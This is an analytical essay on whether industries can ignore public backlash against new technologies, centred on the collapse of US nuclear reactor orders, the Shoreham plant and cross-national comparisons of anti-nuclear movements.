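# Public backlash against new technologies: can an industry ignore a hostile public?

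## What is a public backlash against a technology, and what would ignoring one mean?

A public backlash against a technology is widespread hostility to it, or to the companies behind it, that people act on as well as report to pollsters. They march, sue, vote against the politicians who favour it, or stop buying it. *Innovation and Its Enemies* (Juma, 2016) traces such episodes across some 600 years. Bates (2016), in a discussion of the book, lists its nine cases as coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm machinery, alternating-current electricity, mechanical refrigeration, recorded sound, transgenic crops and a genetically engineered salmon.

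That list can't show that public hostility rarely matters, even though most of the things on it are now ordinary. A technology that opponents killed early leaves little history, so a collection of famous disputes over-represents the technologies that survived. Some commentators expect hostility to lead to regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a regular cycle in which problems with cars, television or the internet accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with rules. Students of nuclear power are less sure. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of Western Europe, concludes that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to bring in anti-nuclear policy.

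Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for four things.

### A poll, a vote, a movement, a law

An unfavourable poll is the weakest of the four, because answering one takes almost no effort. A 1984 German poll caused a shock when the share of people who called technology a good thing fell to 32%, from 72% in 1966 (Bauer, 1995, *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology, and biotechnology*). Yet by Bauer's account computers met no mass resistance in those years, apart from German disputes over a population census and a machine-readable identity card. Nuclear power met a great deal. It would have been hard to tell from a general dislike of technology which of the two was in trouble.

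Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or buy. Buying is harder to interpret than voting. Bauer distinguishes a deliberate boycott from simply "not buying", which may come from habit, ignorance or lack of money, and points out that the two can have the same effect. Either can leave a maker with unsold stock, but only the boycott is a sign of backlash.

Organised opposition can be far smaller than a majority, but it needs people who will give time and money. Anti-nuclear groups in different countries used similar tactics, such as occupying building sites, going to court, marching and collecting signatures. A few hundred determined residents can do all of this while the rest of the country approves of what they oppose. Most of a country can also dislike a technology without a single group forming to oppose it.

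Only a binding restriction compels a company to do anything. A binding restriction is a law, a court ruling, a refused licence or an official moratorium, which is a halt that a government declares for a set or open period. Binding restrictions can be indirect. Opponents of margarine in the United States obtained laws on its taxation, labelling, production and sale, which Juma interprets as an attempt to block the product. A de facto restriction is a halt in practice without a law, as when approvals stop coming or shops refuse the goods. A binding restriction is not always final, because a higher government's law can override stricter state or local rules, which is called pre-emption.

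An invented case shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a country's car parks replace their attendants with camera gates that read number plates and keep the records. Of every 100 drivers, 70 tell a pollster that they dislike the gates. When the pollster asks those 70 what will decide their vote, two mention gates and the others talk about rent, hospitals and taxes. Both large parties like the gates, so even those two have nobody to vote for. Drivers keep parking because there is only one car park next to the station. A campaign group forms but has nothing to challenge, because a gate needs no licence. Ten years later, 70 of every 100 drivers still dislike the gates, and every car park has one.

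### What counts as ignoring, and what counts as harm

A company ignores a backlash when it doesn't change what people object to. It may carry on as before, or say little and wait for attention to move elsewhere. It may also spend heavily on advertising and friendly experts without changing the product. This still counts as ignoring the backlash, because a company that pays only for persuasion has decided that the problem is the public's understanding. Bauer thinks this is naive, since people who start from different assumptions draw different conclusions from the same information.

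An industry responds to a backlash when it redesigns the product, compensates the people who bear the risk or moves to a place that wants the technology. Self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and enforces itself, counts as a response if it changes what companies do, and as persuasion if it only changes what they publish.

A ban is the most obvious harm a backlash can do to an industry, and perhaps the rarest. Delay is more common, and the best figures for it come from mining, where Clark University's *Clark U. research* summarises a study of conflicts between companies and local communities. Interviewees named delay as the most frequent cost, at roughly $20 million a week for projects worth $3–5 billion. At that rate, a year's delay costs about a billion dollars, or between a fifth and a third of the project's value. The largest losses came from projects that companies could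 not pursue at all. These figures are for mines rather than new technologies, but a half-finished power station ties up capital in much the same way.

Public hostility can also raise costs. Bauer cites an estimate that electricity from nuclear plants cost 5.71 times as much per unit in 1980 as in 1968, and attributes the increase at least partly to the safety standards that public scrutiny brought. The size of that effect is disputed.

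A backlash can also move investment without any new rule. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied German drug companies during the campaign against genetic engineering. They found that protest weakened the technology's champions inside the firms, divided managers and made investment look more uncertain. Some firms then shifted money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. The country lost that investment, but the industry as a whole may only have moved it elsewhere. Whether a backlash "worked" therefore depends on whether one is judging its effect on the country or on the industry.

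All these harms are hard to measure, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the hostility. The usual substitute is to compare the industry's growth with its own plans. World nuclear output in 1990 was about half of what the industry had projected in 1977, and between those years the industry cut its forecast for 2000 by more than three-quarters. Bauer warns that other forces also affected nuclear power, and he calls the early predictions exuberant, so these figures are a weak measure of harm.

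### What people think they stand to lose

Calestous Juma, who taught at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that people turn on a technology because they resist loss, whether of income, identity, worldview or power. In The Conversation's *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, an interview about his book, he rejects the idea that they do so because it is new or because they are ignorant. Expecting a loss is enough to cause resistance, and Juma holds that perception drives it far more than evidence does.

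In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?*, Juma argues that opposition grows when people believe that a small group will get the benefits while the risks spread widely, and when they expect the risks soon and the benefits late. A promise that future generations will be grateful therefore does little for a company now. Juma also thinks that arguments about health or safety often have an unspoken economic grievance beneath them, and that scientific evidence may harden the opposition if it doesn't address that grievance.

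*Innovation and its enemies*, an article from the World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), says resistance to technology typically comes from established industries and social orders that fear displacement. Opponents of a technology are therefore not always weak, and a count of the public's victories may include some that were victories for a rival product.

The account is persuasive about motives, but it is very hard to refute, because almost any objection qualifies if a threat to somebody's worldview counts as a loss. Bauer focuses on effects rather than causes. He compares resistance to acute pain, which signals that something is going wrong, draws attention and changes behaviour. He also reports the complaint that the word "resistance" is biased towards managers, because it implies that the people who object are the problem. "Backlash" has some of the same bias, though a hostile public may be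 right about the risk.

Juma says only that the balance of power in society decides who wins. For nearly 400 years Ottoman rulers opposed the printing of the Koran, which threatened the authority of religious leaders, and they gave way slowly once print seemed to strengthen their own rule. His explanation is surely correct as history, but it offers little help in predicting who will win, because nobody knows in advance where the balance lies.

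### Five conditions for hostility to become restriction

Scholars of protest and policymaking have been more specific. Their work suggests five conditions that may turn hostility into restriction. Each is a hypothesis that the history of a particular technology could contradict.

An elite split is open disagreement about the technology among leading politicians and parties. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a comparison of anti-nuclear movements in 18 countries, thinks it extremely unlikely that a movement will get far against a united elite. He borrows a theory that politicians weigh their own preferences against the position most likely to get them re-elected, and shift when the gap between the two seems to threaten their re-election. If every party backs the technology, the gap threatens none of them, so Kolb treats elite conflict as necessary for public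 opinion to count. But parties may split because the public has already turned against the technology, in which case the split is an effect of the backlash. Kolb cites an earlier finding that a party's view of nuclear energy depended more on whether it was in government than on its programme, with opposition parties more critical. That looks a lot like parties taking up an existing grievance because it was useful to them.

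Sunk investment, the money a company or state has put into a technology and would lose by abandoning it, may matter as much. The hypothesis is that a technology is easier to restrict while little has been invested in it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, sets out the best-known form of this idea, which comes from the British historian of science David Collingridge. Early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, too many interests depend on it. Kolb applies the same reasoning to nuclear reactors. He expected protest movements to do better in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where protest began while nuclear power was still a government plan, than in countries with plants already running.

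Austria doesn't fit this well. It finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, but a 1978 referendum stopped it from opening. The law-review article raises a broader difficulty, which is that industrial countries have repeatedly imposed controls on cars and factories long after these were everywhere. Perhaps sunk investment protects a technology from abolition much more than from regulation.

Opponents also need somewhere to go. An access point is a body that they can reach and that has the power to stop a project, such as a court, a council, a state or a referendum. Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies, is an early statement of the idea. Kolb turned it into an index with six parts:

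- how the executive relates to the legislature
- how federal the country is
- whether parliament has a second chamber
- whether citizens can force or hold referendums
- how strong the courts' power of review is
- how many parties effectively compete

The technology matters here as well as the constitution. Bauer observes that a nuclear plant presents a yes-or-no choice, while computers offer people many small choices about how far to adopt them, which may keep resistance from growing into a movement. A reactor also needs a site and a licence, which a desktop computer does not. Courts that are open to campaigners are also open to companies.

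Companies can restrict a technology without any action by the state. An intermediary buyer, such as a supermarket, buys from the maker and sells to the public, and it can refuse the product. If it can easily switch to a substitute, a modest number of angry customers may be enough to make it refuse. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argued that researchers had focused too much on governments, and that the structure of the industry was a primary reason the movement against genetically modified crops did so well in Western Europe. From its own study of those crops, the Sentience Institute concludes more broadly that campaigns affect adoption more readily when buyers can put more pressure on sellers than sellers can on buyers. According to Bauer and Gaskell, in *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology*, the industry had assumed that regulators were the only hurdle before the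 market, but public opinion turned out to be another.

The remaining condition is high salience, which often follows a focusing event, an accident or scandal that suddenly draws public attention to a risk. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition from the political scientist Thomas Birkland. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal possible harm to a particular place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The standard example is the grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez. It ended what Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes as a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed. School shootings in the United States also draw wide attention, but they seldom change the law, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the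 problem. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events, since nobody can tell beforehand which will have any effect. This weakens the hypothesis, because an accident that led to no law can always be dismissed afterward as not focusing enough.

Kolb expects disagreement among politicians to help a movement, but Birkland found that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania had less concrete results than the oil spill partly because the politics of nuclear power were already so polarised. Both could be true, because disagreement breaks a consensus in favour of a technology but can then just as easily block a new law against it. Which side gains from the deadlock may depend on whether the technology needs official permission to proceed, as a reactor does and the car-park gate does not.

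With five conditions and only a handful of technologies, an explanation can fit by chance. Kolb criticizes earlier studies of protest for drawing more conclusions than their cases could support, and for mostly picking strong or successful movements. To avoid these problems, he ran a statistical test across all 18 countries. The motor car and early textile machinery, whose opponents lost, offer a rougher check against the second problem. If the conditions that accompany a ban were also present in those cases, they explain less than they seem to.

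## Was it the public or the cost that stopped new reactors in the United States?

American utilities, the companies that supply electricity, ordered 251 nuclear reactors up to 1978 and then none for about thirty years. A utility bought its reactor from a manufacturer such as Westinghouse or General Electric. The utility needed a construction permit and later an operating licence from the federal government, which regulated reactors through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from 1975. It usually needed its state's approval as well.

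A common explanation is that the public stopped new reactor orders, especially after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Cohen and Lichter made a version of this argument in *Nuclear Power* in 1983. They held that activists, concerned citizens and above all the mass media had taken decisions away from professionals, and that this was the largest reason for the lack of new orders. If they were right, the hostility should have come before orders fell.

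### Orders, polls and building times

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts a reactor as ordered once a utility contracts for its steam supply system, because backing out costs money from then on. The table lists those orders and cancellations alongside construction permits from the agency's *Nuclear Generating Units, 1955-2011*. The polling comes from two sources. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the months after the accident. The other source is Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. Rosa, a sociologist, had already reviewed three decades of polling with Riley Dunlap. The building times come from *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, an article by Koomey and Nathan Hultman.

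| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Construction permits | Opinion on building more plants | Shortest building time for plants begun that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | – | About five years |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 14 | – | Rising |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 23 | Large majority in favour | At its peak |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | Large majority in favour | Below the peak |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | Three to one in favour | Below the peak |
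| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | Large majority in favour | Below the peak |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 13 | Two to one in favour | Below the peak |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 2 | Lead in favour falls from 26 points to 1 after the accident | – |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 12 points in favour (January) | – |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Ambivalent | – |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | Ambivalent | – |

Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975. Most people still wanted more plants, so national opinion can't explain the drop. From 1975 to 1978 utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 38. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100, 52 of them before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, count cancellations from 1960 to 2010 and put 40% of them before the accident. Their share is lower because cancellations continued after 1982. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor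 they had ordered after 1973. So the accident did not start the decline, though it may have prevented a recovery.

The accident also affected national opinion less than its reputation suggests. In the Harris poll, supporters' lead over opponents of building more plants shrank to one percentage point, but it was back to 19 by August 1979. Opponents led twice that autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters were ahead by 12 points. According to Rosa, the public remained ambivalent until the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union in 1986, after which a large majority opposed new plants. By then American utilities had ordered no new reactors for eight years. All these poll figures depend heavily on wording. Among twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points with how much reassurance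 the question offered.

The only indicator of salience is a rough one, the number of questions pollsters asked about energy each year. Bolsen and Cook counted them in *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006* and found a peak of about 600 in 1979. There was also an oil crisis that year, so the peak can't be attributed to the Three Mile Island accident alone.

Local opposition may have contributed to some reactor cancellations before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1972, the first year of cancellations, a New York utility gave up its Bell Station plant after residents objected that it would heat Cayuga Lake, and environmentalists fought another company's plan to cool two reactors with Hudson River water. Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* reports that Georgia Power cited citizen opposition and regulatory changes when it dropped two units at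 its Vogtle site in 1974, though critics blamed its management. In October 1978, five months before the accident, a Harris poll found 56% against a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% in favour, a sharp reversal of earlier results.

### The case for cost

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons utilities gave for the 100 cancellations, either from the companies themselves or from the rulings of state commissions. Slower growth in demand was a reason for about half of the cancelled units, and trouble raising money was a reason for 44. Changing regulation contributed to 37 cancellations but was never the only reason. Utilities said that another source of power had become cheaper in 18 cases, and states refused approval in six. Most units were cancelled for more than one reason, and the agency warned that how often a reason appears is a poor measure of its importance.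 The count may also be skewed, because a utility that wanted its state commission to let it charge customers for an abandoned plant probably found it easier to blame falling demand than its own mistakes.

The slowdown in demand was real, though. Until 1972, regional forecasts put growth in peak demand at about 7% a year or more, which meant roughly doubling the country's generating capacity in a decade. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 then raised electricity prices and slowed the economy, and by 1981 the forecasts had dropped to 1.8–4.2% a year. Utilities like to have 15–20% more capacity than their peak demand. Koomey calculates that the national margin was 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and stayed at 30% or more until 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little use for plants that would take most of a decade to build.

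Money was the other main problem. Private utilities raised 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53% in 1980, when interest rates were climbing towards 20%. In 1974, utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects, mainly because their finances were worsening, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Nuclear plants were affected most because they cost more and took longer to build than other plants, which gave interest more time to accumulate.

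The same slump led utilities to cancel 39 coal, oil and gas units between 1972 and 1982, with a combined capacity of about 23,000 megawatts. The cancelled reactors totaled almost 110,000 megawatts. The difference is consistent with the financial explanation, but it could also be because reactors had more determined opponents than coal plants did.

Reactors were also becoming more expensive to build. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas forecasters normally assume it will fall by a few per cent. Costs rose within each of the four main standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest, so newer and larger designs don't fully explain the increase.

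For one Westinghouse design, they traced 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than to the plant's materials and direct construction labour. Part of this looks like bad management. According to interviews from the period, craft workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in each other's way. Koomey adds that companies began building with as little as 10% of a design complete.

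### Did opposition raise the cost?

People who think protest stopped new reactors can accept nearly all of this and reply that opposition helped make reactors expensive. A licensing hearing or lawsuit adds months, during which the utility pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. A new safety rule in the middle of construction can force crews to tear out finished work. Opponents could cause such delays and rule changes. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how activists against Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire learned enough engineering and regulatory law to identify each plant's faults. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months and began to require approved evacuation plans. The Energy Information Administration thought regulation was never enough reason to abandon a plant, but that it could lengthen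 construction and raise costs until coal was cheaper.

The best evidence for this reply comes from the plants that were under construction in March 1979. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes a 2016 study of 349 reactors in seven countries by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, in which the United States is an outlier. Costs and building times rose sharply for the American plants then under construction, which were about a third of the country's fleet according to the institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. The institute campaigns for cheaper nuclear power, but the data are public.

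*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objected to Lovering and her co-authors' use of overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night and no interest fell due. This measure leaves out one of the main ways in which delay costs money, including delay that opponents cause. But it also means that the interest rates of 1979 to 1981 cannot account directly for the jump in overnight cost after the accident. They may still have contributed indirectly, if utilities short of money and customers slowed the work and kept staff on site for longer.

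One estimate of regulation's effect comes from Eash-Gates and colleagues, who attributed about 30% of the rise in the cost of containment buildings between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. A containment building is the thick shell around a reactor. Its direct cost was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in the years they examined, so the estimate covers only a small part of a plant's cost. They also found that nuclear construction productivity fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, as new rules were being introduced.

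*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two government cost estimates for the same kind of reactor entering service in 1987. A well-run project was estimated to cost $1.46 billion and take 72 months, and a typical one $2.53 billion and 98 months. The paper models a whole plant to divide the difference among those who might have caused it. It attributes 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the delay to the regulator, and 41% of the extra cost to the design and management team.

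Most of the 22% of extra cost attributed to the regulator depends on the assumption that the regulator was to blame for rework caused by unfinished designs. Koomey says the designs were unfinished because the industry was in too much of a hurry. If Koomey is right, the regulator's share falls to roughly 2%, because the regulator is then not responsible for that rework or the interest that built up during it.

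Neither figure measures the public's effect, because regulators had other reasons to tighten the rules. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and years of experience with running reactors had exposed real faults that regulators would have had to deal with even without protesters. But lawsuits could delay a plant without any new rule. Koomey doubts that anyone will divide the blame exactly, but judges that the other causes together contributed more than the accident to the lack of new orders. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 1989 that utilities had no plans for new plants because of both higher costs and strong public opposition, and did not try to rank the two.

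Orders for new reactors collapsed in 1974 and 1975, before the Three Mile Island accident and the rules that followed it. Falling demand and scarce money are enough to explain the collapse. Opposition probably did make the plants already under construction slower and more expensive to build, but no one has isolated how much of the delay and expense it caused.

### California makes waste a question of cost

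Laws aimed at reactors stopped few of them. The most important were those California's legislature passed just before a June 1976 vote on Proposition 15, as a milder alternative to it. Proposition 15 would have blocked new reactors and cut the output of existing ones unless the federal limit on accident liability was removed and the legislature was satisfied about safety and waste. Voters rejected it by about two to one. The legislature's laws barred the state from approving new nuclear sites until the federal government had settled what to do with spent fuel and waste, and until a state commission had studied building reactors underground. Plants already under construction were exempt.

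The law affected reactor projects within three years. San Diego Gas and Electric cancelled its two planned Sundesert reactors in 1978. To build them, it would have needed an exemption that the legislature might not have granted. Pacific Gas and Electric cancelled two more, at Stanislaus, in 1979.

Pacific Gas and Electric also challenged the law in court, arguing that federal law on nuclear power pre-empted it. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for California. It held that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but that states may decide whether they need a power plant and can afford it. California had argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its spent fuel might have to shut early, which made its cost unpredictable, and the justices accepted that the law's purpose was economic. A state that openly banned reactors as dangerous would have lost, so although many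 supporters of the law surely cared most about safety, California had to defend it on economic grounds. This is one more reason why public opposition and cost are so hard to separate.

Other states followed. Oregon's voters decided in 1980 that any new reactor would need both a federal waste repository and approval in a statewide ballot. Massachusetts adopted restrictions by referendum in 1982, and Wisconsin and Illinois passed their own waste conditions later in the decade. These rules stopped almost nothing when they were new, because no utility was trying to order a reactor. Several states have since loosened them.

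### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, east of New York City, is the clearest American case of opponents stopping a reactor that was ready to run. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in the 1960s and expected it to cost less than $100 million. Local objectors drew out the federal hearings, and LILCO did not get its construction permit until 1973. By then it had also enlarged the design. Construction was slow, for reasons common to the period, and the price kept rising. In June 1979, about ten weeks after Three Mile Island, some 15,000 people demonstrated at the site and the police arrested hundreds.

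The evacuation rule stopped Shoreham. The NRC now required a workable plan for evacuating the area within roughly ten miles of a plant before it could run at full power. Such a plan normally relied on local police to direct traffic and local officials to give the orders.

Long Island is narrow and the roads off it run west through New York City, so people living east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the plant to escape. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect residents, and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO proposed to run an evacuation with its own employees instead, but New York's courts ruled that a private company could not take over the powers of the police.

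Lanouette's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* puts the cost of the finished Shoreham plant at $4.2 billion after twelve years of work. The NRC allowed low-power tests in 1985, so Shoreham ran briefly, but it never supplied electricity commercially. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could license a plant even when local governments refused to cooperate, and it granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed with Cuomo to give up the plant, whose cost had reached about $5.5 billion. A state authority bought it for one dollar to dismantle it, and LILCO's customers paid for much of the loss through higher bills.

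Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across the state line, by refusing to help plan an evacuation. Seabrook's owners kept seeking a license until the new rule took effect, and the NRC licensed the plant in 1990. The refusal worked at Shoreham partly because it lasted until LILCO, under heavy financial strain, preferred to settle.

### Which of the five conditions held?

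Opponents could fight reactors through federal hearings, state commissions, courts, ballots and a county legislature, and they won in several of these. But state refusals, the California law and Shoreham together account for only about a dozen reactors, compared with 100 cancellations by 1982.

Political leaders were divided over new reactors in some states, but much less so in Washington. California's legislature and New York's governor turned against new plants, while federal policy in 1989 was still to keep nuclear power as an option.

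Sunk investment protected reactors more or less as Kolb expected. Construction had begun on only 18 of the 100 reactors that utilities cancelled by the end of 1982, and plants further along usually survived. The number of working reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, even as public opinion turned firmly against building more. But money already spent did not guarantee completion. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, the Washington Public Power Supply System indefinitely deferred a reactor that was 60% complete after spending $2.1 billion on it. State commissions also made plants easier to abandon by usually letting utilities recover most of the cost from customers and taxpayers.

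The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came too late to explain the drop in reactor orders, but without it there would probably have been no evacuation rule for Suffolk County to use against the Shoreham plant.

The remaining condition, an intermediary buyer that can refuse the product, was the one most fully met. Utilities stood between the reactor makers and the public, and they stopped buying in 1974 and 1975. They did so mainly because they had too much capacity and too little money, rather than because of public anger, which can lead a supermarket to clear a shelf.

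## Why did anti-nuclear movements succeed in some countries and fail in others?

Oil prices jumped for every industrial country in 1973, and by the end of the 1970s nearly every rich democracy that wanted reactors had a movement against them. But their nuclear programmes ended up very different. France kept building quickly. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway gave up nuclear power before they had a commercial reactor, and Austria finished one but never switched it on. Slower growth in demand and expensive borrowing explain most of the American cancellations. Both affected all these countries, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

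### Open states and strong states

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt looked for the explanation in how states are organised. He compared France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States, where similar alliances of industry and officials had promoted nuclear power in its early years.

He rated each state on two measures, openness and capacity. Openness is how easily people outside the government can get their demands considered. It is greater where there are many parties, a legislature that can check ministers, and regular contact between ministries and interest groups. Capacity is how well a state can carry out the policies it has adopted. It is greater where the government is centralised and controls much of the country's investment, and where courts seldom overrule it.

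| Country | Open? | High capacity? | Kitschelt's conclusion | Average plant delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Opponents worked through parties and official channels, and the government changed its policy | 26 months |
| United States | Yes | No | Opponents won a larger say in decisions, and policy stalled | 86 months |
| West Germany | No | No | Opponents combined lawsuits with confrontation, policy stalled, and a new party formed | 56 months |
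| France | No | Yes | Opponents turned to confrontation and won little, and the programme went ahead | 16 months |

Among plants due to open between 1976 and 1980, delays were longest in the two countries with low capacity, as Kitschelt would expect. But money and management problems also held up American plants, so the length of a delay is a poor guide to what protesters achieved. Kitschelt also considered a rival theory, that governments protect nuclear power more firmly when their country has no strong oil companies. This fits France and the United States, but not West Germany and Sweden, which also had fairly weak energy industries and still backed away from a full commitment to nuclear power.

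Kitschelt grouped Sweden with the United States and West Germany with France, but other researchers have rated these countries differently. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, considered West Germany quite open because it is federal and has strong courts. Kolb's six-part index of constitutional features gives West Germany 8 out of 12 points, the same as the United States, and Sweden only 2. The researchers disagree partly about what openness means. Sweden consulted widely before making decisions but gave opponents few ways to block them afterwards. Because the comparison covers only four countries, moving one to another category changes the conclusion.

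Kriesi also doubted that openness and capacity are separate. Federalism, independent courts and a fragmented civil service give outsiders access to decisions and make it hard for a government to get things done. He therefore combined the two measures into one scale, from strong states to weak ones. In weak states, a movement struggles to win new policies, such as a solar power programme, but can block policies more easily because it needs only a veto. This helps explain why the American and German movements could delay reactors without winning a different energy policy.

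Hilson, in *Critiquing Kitschelt*, argues that Kitschelt was wrong about how often French opponents of nuclear power went to court, and that his framework collapses as a result. Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, did find considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France, as well as in the United States and West Germany. But even if Kitschelt misjudged the French protesters' tactics, he was right that they gained little, and their lawsuits achieved almost nothing. According to Kolb, France had no atomic energy law setting out safety principles, so opponents could challenge little except the licensing procedure. Between 1975 and 1981 they sued over more than fourteen planned plants, and the courts generally dismissed the cases or ruled against them. In one of the few cases they won, an appeal court reversed the decision within months.

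### Counting the reactors that nobody built

Kolb followed 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, up to the Chernobyl accident. To judge a movement's effect, he needed to know how many reactors a country would have had without it.

The share of a country's electricity that comes from nuclear power does not show how successful its anti-nuclear movement was. The share was 37% in Switzerland and 12% in Canada, although Swiss opponents had been far more successful than Canadian ones. Earlier researchers had compared the reactors a country built with an official forecast, but the result depends on the choice of forecast. American nuclear capacity in 1988 was 57% below a forecast made in 1974, while capacity in 1990 was only 13% below one made in 1982. Belgium exceeded its forecast by 324% in the first comparison and by 4% in the second.

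Kolb counted individual reactors instead. He divided the number that a country planned and then dropped, or closed before Chernobyl, by the total it had intended to have. Scores range from 0% for a country that built everything it planned to 100% for one that ended up with no nuclear power. The Netherlands had two small reactors running by 1973, and in 1974 its government proposed three more. It never built them, so the country dropped three of an intended five reactors and scores 60%.

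Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway all score 100%. The Netherlands comes next, followed by Switzerland at 44%, the United States at 40%, Spain at 39%, West Germany at 34%, Italy at 25%, Finland at 20% and Sweden at 8%. Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and Japan score 0%.

Kolb then tested which features of a country went with a high score, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b. It takes every pair of countries, 153 in this case, and checks whether the one that ranks higher on, say, hostile opinion also ranks higher on reactors prevented. The result is 1 if the two rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, with an adjustment for ties. In the table, an asterisk marks results that would arise less than one time in 20 if there were no real relationship.

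| Feature of the country or movement | All 18 countries | Without Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Elite split over nuclear power | 0.63* | 0.59* |
| Opponents aimed to prevent a first reactor | 0.60* | – |
| Hostile public opinion | 0.57* | 0.43* |
| Small population | 0.58* | 0.20 |
| Strong anti-nuclear movement | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Open political institutions | 0.11 | 0.51* |
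| Large swings between elections | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Dependence on imported energy | 0.02 | −0.27 |

Splits among elites had the strongest relationship with success, and the relationship held in both groups of countries. Preventing a first reactor was also much easier than stopping a programme already under way. The four countries where opponents were trying to prevent a first reactor were all small, and once Kolb excluded them, population size no longer mattered much.

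Open institutions showed the reverse pattern, making almost no difference across all 18 countries but a good deal among the 14 that remained. Kolb attributes this to sunk investment. A government that hasn't built anything can drop a plan to avoid a fight, whereas opponents of an existing programme have to obstruct it piece by piece, which requires the access points that open institutions provide. Kolb draws here on *Government Credible Commitment to the Nuclear Power Industry* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001), which examines why opposition hurt the American industry while France, Japan and other countries kept promoting nuclear power despite similar opposition.

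Strong movements did not always succeed. Kolb rated the French movement 8 out of 8 for strength, yet France built its programme anyway, while the Dutch movement, which he rated 3, did far better. Strength still correlates positively with success in both of his groups of countries. The correlation falls just short of significance, but significance is hard to reach with so few countries. Among the 14, combining strength with open institutions gave a correlation of 0.56, slightly higher than for open institutions alone. A strong movement may well help where institutions give it access points.

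### How far to trust the correlations

Countries with hostile publics also tended to have divided politicians, with a correlation of 0.49, and the four countries that never began were all small, hostile to nuclear power and politically divided. With 18 cases, it is close to impossible to separate how much each of these features contributed.

Some of the measures also overlap with the outcome they are meant to explain. Kolb gave his highest rating for elite splits to countries where at least one major party opposed new reactors or wanted to abandon nuclear power. If that party is in government, the rating is almost the same thing as the outcome. His figures for public opinion are mostly averages from 1978 to 1984, but Denmark's government had already shelved its plans in 1976. For Austria, the opinion figure is the margin of the referendum that stopped the plant.

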